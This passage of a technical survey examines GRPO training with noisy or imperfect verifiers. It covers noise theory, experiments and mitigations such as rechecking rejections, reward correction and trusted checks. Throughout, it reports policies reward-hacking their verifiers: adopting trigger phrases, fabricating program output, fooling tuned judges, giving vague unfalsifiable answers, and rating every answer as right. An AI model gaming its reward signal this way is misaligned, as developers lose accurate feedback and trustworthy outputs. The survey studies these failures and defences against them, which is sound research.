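| Wrong, accepted | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The update pushes two of the eight rollouts the wrong way at full strength. The right answers still have an average advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, half what a perfect verifier would give. If the errors fall on different rollouts each time, they average out over many groups, and the policy learns at about half speed.

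*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with division by the standard deviation, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the table, $\sigma$ is 0.5 with or without the errors, so only $J$ changes the gap.

### The sign of J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues then follow the probability $p$ that the policy answers a question wrongly. In their simplest model it changes at the rate

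$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so $J$ alone decides the direction. Wrong answers fade if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero nothing changes on average. Noise with a positive $J$ would therefore affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier and flipping the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

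| $J$ | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Right responses rejected (%) | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.16 |

In the last two rows, a verifier that guesses leaves the policy roughly where it was, while one slightly worse than guessing destroys it. Responses that ran past the length limit also received no reward, which may have pushed the real $J$ in the last row even lower.

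The general-purpose InternVL2.5-8B approved right and wrong steps almost equally often, so its $J$ is close to zero. If it judged whole responses the same way, a policy trained on its verdicts would learn almost nothing, even though the verifier accepted most of the right work.

These experiments support the claim about direction better than the claim about the end point. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiments don't show whether they would have caught up. The theory no longer predicts that they will when GRPO includes the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty. The pull towards the reference policy then balances the push from the rewards at an accuracy that depends on $J$, and further training does not close the gap.

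Random noise can cause larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used the penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data but no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

The effect of reward noise also depends on the model. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped for 30% of the questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

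### False positives cost more at the same J

The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 validation problems. Rad and colleagues conclude that false negatives were easier to tolerate than false positives. They say this supports their theory of late training, although that theory predicts the opposite order. Under the theory, the share of wrong answers falls as the inverse square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some.

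The formula $J/\sigma$ gives the gap in average advantage between right and wrong responses. When 13% of responses are right, a verifier that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of all responses. Because rewards are so rare, $\sigma$ is small and the gap is 1.56. A verifier that makes only false positives rewards 74% of responses, and the gap is 0.68. In actual groups of eight, the two gaps are closer, roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups in the first case contain no rewards and so provide no training signal.

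Once the policy is right more than half the time, false negatives do more harm than false positives, which fits the theory of late training. By this reasoning, false positives do more harm on questions the policy mostly gets wrong, and false negatives do more harm on questions it mostly gets right. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the errors are random.

### Flipping one rollout is worse than flipping the group

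Random errors that occur at the same rate can also be distributed differently within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and rewarded each rollout by the share of tests it passed. They flipped 10% of the results in four different ways and scored the policy on 90 other problems with clean tests.

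| What they flipped together | Best validation reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 4 |
| Every result in a group | 0.891 | 6 |
| One test for every rollout in a group | 0.893 | 2 |
| Every test for one rollout | 0.864 | 2 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 2 |

Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, and a group in which every rollout is equally good still produces no update. Flipping the reward of a single rollout in such a group produces a large update. With 16 rollouts and a 10% chance of flipping each, about 81% of the groups that should produce no update contain at least one flip. Groups of equally good rollouts become more common as the policy improves, so the noise grows as the useful signal shrinks.

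With whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean runs at up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%. The claim in the paper's title is based mostly on this result. However, the uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At 50% noise, $J$ is zero, yet the best reward reached 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. This is probably because a penalty for responses without a code block remained noise-free, so the policy could still learn to use the right format.

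Gupta and Joshi cite the study by Plesner and colleagues for the advice to prefer a verifier with few false positives, but the current version of that study does not support it. Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. If only one kind of error occurs, every rollout gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both occur, all the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse.

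### A 4-billion-parameter judge and a 30-billion-parameter one

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass.

| Verifier | Best validation reward | Step of the best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 209 on average | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

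The policy trained with the small judge improved on its untrained score of 0.487, but it peaked early and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. Whole-group flips had to reach somewhere between 40% and 50% before they did as much damage.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the tests that really passed, but the small judge also accepted more failed tests than the other did. A developer who checked only how often it accepted passing tests would have missed this problem.

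Size is a plausible explanation, but this comparison cannot establish it. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the two judges also differ in design and training. The larger one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it was training, so the error rates partly reflect how good that policy was. They describe the pattern as consistent with reward hacking but did not identify what the policy was exploiting.

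*VerifyBench* (2025) is a broader, text-only comparison of verifiers that are given a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges of 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges of 92% or more improved it.

The lower figure is surprisingly high. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, 81% accuracy means that $J$ is 0.62, and random errors at that rate should only slow learning. Either the harmful judges made systematic errors, or they were much less accurate on the policy's own responses than on the benchmark. The two figures are therefore a poor guide to how accurate another verifier needs to be.

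### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

An apparently good verifier can ruin a policy. Suppose the policy answers questions either by careful counting, which is right 60% of the time, or by a shortcut, which is right 5% of the time. The verifier judges careful answers perfectly but accepts every shortcut answer.

| Responses using the shortcut (%) | Responses accepted (%) | Responses that are right (%) | $J$ |
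|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 57 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 80 | 33 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 96 | 11 | 0.04 |

At the start, $J$ is 0.89, higher than for most of the language model verifiers described so far. But the shortcut always earns a reward, while careful counting does so only 60% of the time, so GRPO makes the shortcut more common. Accuracy falls throughout, even though $J$ never drops below zero. The rule about the sign of $J$ fails here because it assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance.

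Systematic false negatives, by contrast, mostly disappear. If the verifier rejects right answers in a certain format, GRPO makes that format rarer. Training takes longer, but the policy can still learn the task if it has another way to give a right answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the correct answer, and built specific faults into that program. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

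| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | Stalls below the clean run |
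| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Collapses |

The verifier that rejected answers in English began with a false-negative rate of almost 100%, but training still worked. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

The two word triggers had very different effects. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the programming language, compared with 85.6% for clean training. In both cases the policy adopted a whole style of answer associated with the word. The polite style left the arithmetic intact, so the only damage was that learning stopped once the verifier accepted every rollout, because all the advantages were then zero. With the programming language trigger, the policy wrote a program and then made up its output, and GRPO rewarded the made-up output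 and penalised real calculation.

To predict which will happen, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\operatorname{mean}\{\,a_i : \text{rollout } i \text{ contains } t\,\}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a stall. Rare phrases with a negative value died out and did no harm.

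The last result seems to contradict the shortcut calculation, in which an accepted shortcut always grows, only because that calculation fixes the accuracy of careful counting at 60%. In real training, careful counting improves too, and once it is nearly always right, the shortcut has no advantage left. This can happen before a rare trigger has spread, but it is less likely to if the trigger is common from the start.

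In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept them on only one side. This halved the region of wrongly accepted answers and so lowered the initial false-positive rate. The policy still ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed its estimates steadily in one direction. The task is simple and the faults are artificial, but the result shows that the verifier with the lowest initial error rate does not always train the best policy.

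### The tuned verifier that the policy learned to fool

Verifiers can fail in the same way even when nobody has deliberately introduced errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and a rule checker, and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck every answer the rule checker rejected. The second model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can recover correct answers that the rules miss but can also add false positives.

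| Verifier | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Policy's best average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| With an untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| With the same model, tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Tuning the verifier improved both but removed most of the benefit to the policy. To see why, the team had GPT-4o grade the same training responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the tuned verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's near step 450. From then on, the policy got better at producing text that the verifier wrongly accepted. The accuracies in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later decline.

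Fine-tuning a verifier on ordinary right and wrong answers makes it better at judging genuine attempts, but may not help it judge the text a policy produces as training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier accepts.

Whether a policy finds such a weakness is partly luck, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the same set-up collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, and the policy settled on empty or nearly empty responses within about 170 steps. In another study, a process reward model supplied the reward for whole responses, and a small policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

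### GLM-4.1V-Thinking: weak image verifiers and falling science scores

The clearest multimodal case is in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which describes how the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained vision-language models on many kinds of task at once. The tasks included science and mathematics, documents, charts, video, locating objects and operating software. Each kind had its own verifier, built from rules, a language model or both, and GRPO updated one policy with all the rewards. The team dropped the Kullback–Leibler penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point.

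In the run that failed, the team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for two mixed groups of other questions, one about single images and one about several images. On the single-image questions, the policy changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward but not accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

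The damage spread to other domains. After about step 150, the reward on science and mathematics stopped rising, although its verifier was sound. Average performance on the multimodal benchmarks declined, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, which depend on science and mathematics, dropped sharply. The team concluded that a weak verifier in any one domain can make the whole training run fail.

The account does not explain how the damage spread, but the set-up suggests a way it could have. All the tasks share one set of parameters, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If the verifier wrongly rewards three of the eight responses in a group, their advantages are as large as those of three correct responses would be. The team also found that training on one domain usually helped the others. Bad habits probably carry over too, so a policy that learns to give evasive answers to questions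 about several images may also give them to geometry questions.

Benchmark scores fell, while the reward on the science questions used for training only stalled. The sound verifier may have kept correcting the policy on the questions it covered without preserving the policy's wider ability. That would resemble the hidden losses that DPO caused on MMMU.

The team saw a slower version of this in pilot runs. A policy learned to describe an answer in terms too vague to be false instead of committing to one, and some language model judges scored these descriptions highly. The behaviour appeared only after more than 500 training iterations, so earlier evaluations would have missed it.

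This evidence is important because it comes from a realistic system with several verifiers, but it is thin. The team support their account with one set of training curves. They report no error rates for the weak verifiers and no matching run with only those verifiers repaired, so other causes remain possible. Because the run had two weak verifiers, the curves also cannot show which one did the damage, although the team blame the multi-image one. The team describe these verifiers as poorly tuned, not as small, so the case does not show that a well-tuned small verifier would fail.

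### Random noise in video training

*Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added random errors to the training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on video questions. Its method shows the policy the original clip and several altered versions, for example with the important segment hidden or the frames reversed. A verifier checks whether the answer changes when it should.

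One experiment flipped 10% of the rewards for the altered clips and compared two ways of computing advantages. The first compares the reward for each altered clip with the reward for the original, and its average accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The second averages the rewards for all versions of a clip and compares that average with those for other questions in the batch. Its average accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 64.5% to about 61.3%, which is below the 62.7% that ordinary GRPO reached without added noise.

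The difference makes sense because one flipped reward in the second method changes the advantage of every version of the clip and shifts the batch average that other questions depend on, while in the first it affects only one altered version. The first method was also tested under easier conditions, since the rewards for the original clips stayed clean.

Neither method is plain GRPO, where the rollouts in a group all answer the same question about the same clip, so the result can't tell us how much accuracy GRPO would lose at 10% noise. It shows that the loss from a given amount of noise depends heavily on what the algorithm compares each reward with. The errors were random, so the experiment did not test errors that a policy could exploit.

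### Wrong labels are milder than wrong verdicts

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, corrupted the reference labels used by a rule-based checker but left the checker itself unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on two tasks, pointing to an item in a screenshot and naming the breed of a cat or dog from 37 options. The wrong labels were random boxes elsewhere in the screenshot for the first task and random wrong breeds for the second.

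| Wrong labels (%) | Screenshot accuracy (%) | Breed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| 0 | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| 40 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| 60 | 75.8 | 67.3 |
| 80 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| 100 | 71.0 | 54.7 |

With 80% of the breed labels wrong, the policy still gained more than five points over the untrained model. That sounds astonishing, but the $J$ factor accounts for much of it. A wrong label always makes the checker reject the right breed. It makes the checker accept a given wrong breed only if the label happens to name that breed, which has a chance of 1 in 36. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, then

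$$J = 1-w-\frac{w}{36}.$$

When 80% of the labels are wrong, $J$ is still 0.18. It reaches zero only at about 97% and is slightly negative at 100%, the only setting in which the policy ended below its starting point. Flipping 80% of the verdicts would instead give a $J$ of −0.6.

The same reasoning applies to the screenshots, where a wrong click rarely lands in the random box. For most mislabelled questions, every rollout gets a reward of zero, so the group provides no training signal and the policy does not learn wrong answers from it.

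These results cannot show that a vision-language policy would tolerate a verifier that is wrong 80% of the time, because that tolerance depends on having many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label rewards every wrong answer, and training fails once half the labels are wrong.

Labels that repeat the policy's mistakes are also more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi cite a text-only study that used the model's own wrong answers as labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A small multimodal verifier that shares the policy's visual encoder, like the one in *Guided Verifier*, could cause similar errors.

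Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-2B, and Gupta and Joshi report that these policy models differed widely in how much label corruption they withstood.

### Why an imperfect verifier can be good enough and still ruin training

The claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough comes mainly from experiments in which researchers flipped verdicts at random, while the claim that one weak verifier can ruin training comes from a policy that found something to exploit. Plesner and colleagues saw both patterns when 20% random noise lowered the score by less than a point and a real 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it by about 20 points. The random errors changed on every pass through the data, so the policy could not learn to exploit them, whereas the real judge always gave the same verdict on the same code.

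The length of training can also affect which claim appears true. The GLM run went wrong after about 150 steps, the mathematics runs that collapsed did so within about 170, and the tuned verifier's rewards diverged from true accuracy near step 450. A 100-step trial could end before any of these failures became visible.

Hacking also requires a policy that can produce the response that fools the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that some policies are too weak to do so, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in a setting where Qwen models of similar size did not. A verifier that has worked with one policy may therefore fail with a more capable one.

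Finally, the amount of reward an exploit can earn matters. A policy has many more ways to exploit a model that scores reasoning than a verifier that only compares answers with a reference, since tone, length and layout can all influence the reasoning score. SophiaVL-R1 gives its thinking reward a small weight, which keeps that influence low, but only in groups with both right and wrong answers.

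## Ways to train with an imperfect verifier

The two multimodal safeguards described so far, Trust-GRPO's weight and the asymmetric gating of DPO pairs, reduce a verifier's influence where its judgement looks doubtful. Other safeguards limit what the verifier judges, correct for its errors, improve it, or check it against something more reliable. Most of the evidence for them comes from text. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every safeguard against only one kind of error. Their table of safeguards has only one multimodal entry, Xu and colleagues' two-stage entropy method. Its test used randomly corrupted labels, and its benefit depended on the policy model.

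### Asking a model only when the rules reject

Rule checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so a small model can be most useful for rechecking the rejections. *TinyV* describes a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "true" or "false". The training loop runs this verifier only after a rule checker has rejected an answer. The verifier was trained on 159,000 answers, half right and half wrong, which larger models had labelled.

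Suppose the rule checker rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. The small model recovers a share $s$ of the rejected right answers and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The combined verifier then has

$$J = 1-a(1-s)-f,$$

compared with $1-a$ for the rules alone, so adding the model raises $J$ if $as > f$. With the average rule checker and the small trained verifier that Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured, $a$ is 0.14, $s$ is 0.86 and $f$ is 0.02, and $J$ rises from 0.86 to 0.96. On multiple-choice questions, which are common in multimodal training, $a$ is close to zero, so there the model would mostly add false positives.

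The TinyV team trained two policies on 5,000 mathematics questions. Each cell below gives the score for the rule checker alone, then the score for the rule checker with TinyV.

| Policy | HardVerify-Math (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 → 68.7 | 72.4 → 73.4 | 44.6 → 43.4 | 31.7 → 32.4 | 51.8 → 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.7 → 69.1 | 79.8 → 80.8 | 48.2 → 53.0 | 38.0 → 37.0 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

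The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step takes 6% longer. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.2 points on average. The team also picked training questions on which the rule checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary dataset.

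TinyV helps partly because false negatives can leave a group with no reward at all. Early in training, the rule checker found no correct rollout for 50% of questions, compared with 35% when larger models did the checking. GRPO gets no training signal from the extra 15% of questions.

Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. This is a serious gap, because in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' experiments the policy learned to fool a tuned verifier that had the same role as TinyV. Their untuned verifier did help, but it added 25.7% to the training time.

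### Using a process reward model only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) also applies a rule checker first, but it uses the learned model for a different reason, which is to get a training signal from groups where every answer is wrong. GRPO has nothing to compare in such a group, so a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores the steps instead. Groups with both right and wrong answers are trained with ordinary GRPO, and groups where every answer is right provide no signal. In SophiaVL-R1, by contrast, the scorer's output determines the update both when all the answers are right and when all are wrong.

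For step $j$ of rollout $i$, VeriGate adds up the scores $q$ of that step and all later ones:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} q_{i,k},$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in the step gets the result as its advantage. A step therefore earns credit for what it leads to, and a bias that raises all the sums equally has no effect.

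If step scores lie between 0 and 1, however, the sums can favor a long trace over a better short one. The first step of a five-step trace with perfect scores gets a sum of 5, while the first step of a twenty-step trace that scores 0.5 throughout gets 10.

The runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B show how much the gate matters. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average (%) | Grade-school problems (%) |
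|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule checker | 24.8 | 71.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with a rule checker | 26.6 | 71.8 |
| Process reward model as the whole reward | 10.0 | 31.2 |
| The same, used only when every rollout fails | 26.7 | 71.0 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | 67.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 72.1 |

Without the gate, using the process reward model's scores to reward whole responses severely hurt training, and using them to reward single steps hurt it somewhat. With the gate, both versions beat plain GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length, closed more than half of the gap to VeriGate without any learned verifier.

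Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains that average about 20% for the small policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Over two-thirds of the larger policy's 12% comes from one more right answer on a 30-question competition, which raised its score from 6.67% to 10%.

A second process reward model, not used in training, gave VeriGate's traces an average score of 0.14 and those of the ungated whole-response method 0.03. The model used in training had favored the ungated method, scoring its traces 0.51 and VeriGate's 0.20. The gate therefore seems to reduce exploitation. Both policies still answered fewer than 2% of the questions in this comparison correctly, so better-scored reasoning had not yet led to more right answers.

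The condition "only when every rollout fails" also covers more of training than it may suggest. Before training, the small policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of questions in the MATH dataset and on 82.9% in a harder one. Every trace that the scorer promotes in such a group ends in a wrong answer. These experiments all used text; with images, a scorer that overlooks a misread picture could promote the misreading.

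### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can remove the errors' average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}.$$

Suppose both error rates are a quarter, so $J$ is 0.5. An accepted response then gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.5. The verifier accepts a right response three times out of four, so its average corrected reward is $0.75\times1.5-0.25\times0.5=1$. A wrong response averages $0.25\times1.5-0.75\times0.5=0$. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give, although any single reward can still be wrong.

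Ordinary GRPO undoes this correction. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift by $\rho^+$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the division by $J$, which leaves the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation.

With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This strengthens the rewards relative to the Kullback–Leibler penalty but doesn't change which responses they favour. Egashira and colleagues describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate. One result supports this. Under light artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with the correction, compared with 59.8% without it and 65.7% with noiseless rewards. Removing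 noise cannot explain a score above the noiseless one, so part of the gain probably came from larger updates.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tried real reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They set aside about 1,500 grade-school problems, 20% of the total, and changed the numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. They measured the reward models' error rates on these answers and trained on the remaining problems. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points.

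The paper's control run corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual division, which should have left the advantages unchanged. Yet compared with training without the correction, accuracy was 3.7 points lower for one reward model and 0.8 points higher for the other. Differences of a few points can therefore arise without any real change in the method.

### Rechecking a tenth of the rejections

A second kind of correction needs only the false-negative rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the forward correction. It reweights the terms of the gradient so that their average points in the direction a perfect verifier would give. One rate can be enough because, if each accepted response gets the weight $\rho^-$ and each rejected one $\rho^--1$, the weights of right responses average zero and those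 of wrong responses average $-J$. On average, the update then pushes down wrong responses and leaves right ones alone, and neither weight depends on $\rho^+$.

Cai and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers that a rule checker rejects by having a small language model recheck some of the rejections during training. Suppose the rule checker accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts, all of them correct, and rejects 700. The small model rechecks 70 of the rejections and judges 7 correct. That suggests about 70 of the 700 are correct, so the rule checker missed about 70 of 370 correct answers, or 19%.

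The small model's errors affect the estimate. If it also accepts 5% of wrong answers, it will accept about ten answers instead of seven, and the estimate rises to 25%. But an occasional mistake shifts a weight only slightly, whereas in TinyV it directly rewards a wrong rollout. However, the correction does not identify which rejected rollouts were right.

Gupta and Joshi report rechecking about 10% of the rejections. When the artificial errors depended on the answer's format, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The experiments used text-only mathematics.

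### When errors follow the policy's own mistakes

Both corrections assume one error rate for all right responses and one for all wrong responses. Zhu and Kang (2026) broke this assumption in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as reference labels. With half the labels wrong, none of the modified algorithms they tried clearly beat plain GRPO. On MATH-500, the best scored more than three points below GRPO trained with clean labels. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates.

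For example, suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one popular wrong answer 40% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the label is that popular wrong answer, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts two-thirds of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.67. If half of all questions have labels like this and the rest have correct labels, the overall $J$ is still positive, at 0.17. A correction that divides by the overall $J$ makes every update six times larger, including those that train the policy toward wrong answers.

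The same problem can arise whenever error rates differ between kinds of question. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found that false-negative rates differ between languages, so a single correction cannot fit them all. OmniVerifier-7B's uneven performance on positions, counts and mazes suggests that multimodal verifiers would also need separate corrections for different kinds of question.

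*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether sampling more rollouts per question makes up for verifier errors. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy gap from these errors persisted even with many more rollouts.

Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions by hand and found errors in 372. One person proposed each correction and another checked it. Across five models, training on the corrected labels gave accuracy 5 to 12% higher than training on the originals. Correcting labels by hand is slow, but it removes errors that corrections based on average error rates cannot.

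### A more accurate verifier can add very little

Replacing a poor verifier with a better one can improve the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a trained answer checker that classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify. Using xVerify as the source of rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

One reason is that the policy can adapt to the weaker checker. The policy trained with Math-Verify learned to put its answers in the box that the program checks, which removes many false negatives without a better verifier. On a fixed test set, a more accurate verifier still gets full credit for recognising unusual formats, even if the policy soon stops using them.

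The form of a verifier's output may matter more than a few points of accuracy. In experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgement, but not one that only classified answers. Simple patterns had fooled verifiers that wrote out their judgements in up to 77.9% of cases, while the classifiers remained robust. This evidence comes from text-only mathematics with a reference answer, where a classifier's task is much narrower than scoring visual reasoning.

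### Switching to a trusted checker now and then

Egashira and colleagues also tested regularly switching from the faulty verifier to a perfect one during training on their arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that where training had previously stalled, using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to keep the policy from getting stuck, although it learned more slowly. Where the fault had caused collapse, training needed the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that the faulty verifier rewarded.

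The earlier example, in which careful counting is right 60% of the time and a shortcut that the verifier always accepts is right 5% of the time, helps explain the difference. If a share $t$ of training steps uses a trusted checker, the shortcut earns an average reward of $1-0.95t$, and careful counting earns 0.6. The shortcut earns less only when $t$ exceeds 42%. If careful counting were right 90% of the time, 11% would be enough. The calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling, but it suggests that trusted checks matter most when the policy is weak, because the shortcut is then most attractive.

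Choosing which questions to check can reduce the number of checks needed. Gupta and Joshi report that, in training that otherwise used no labels, adding correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. These tests also used text. For questions about images, a trusted check may need a person to look at the picture, and checking half of all training steps that way would be impractical.

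### Retraining the verifier on responses that fool it

A developer who knows which responses fool a verifier can train it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched a judge's own output distribution for short texts that made it approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on those texts. In GRPO runs with ten random seeds, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets recurred with the retrained judge.

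The medians were 168 and 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the average. A new search also found other texts that the retrained judge accepted in between 8.75% and 31% of cases. The protection covered only the weaknesses that this policy would otherwise have found. The researchers tested only one policy with one judge, and used no images.

Here the search came before training. A developer could instead collect wrong answers that the verifier accepted during training, retrain the verifier on them and then continue training the policy. This would target the policy's current behaviour, but the developer would need a trusted way to identify the wrong answers, because retraining the verifier on its own labels would teach it to repeat its mistakes.

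### When the policy is its own verifier

A single model can write an answer and then score it, so there is no need to run a second model. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to do this in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, then a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. At test time, it answers each question several times, and the answer with the highest score is used.

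The first attempt rewarded the model for giving a high score to a right answer or a low score to a wrong one. Within 17 training steps, the model was giving almost every answer a score of 1. Most answers were right by then, so a high score usually earned the reward.

They replaced this with a ranking reward, which is the share of comparisons within a group that the score gets right:

$$R_i^{p}=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}\mathbf 1\{(s_i-s_j)(R_i^{a}-R_j^{a})>0\}.$$

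Here $s_i$ is the model's score for rollout $i$, $R_i^a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C_i$ contains the rollouts whose correctness differs from that of rollout $i$. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the ranking reward is zero for every rollout.

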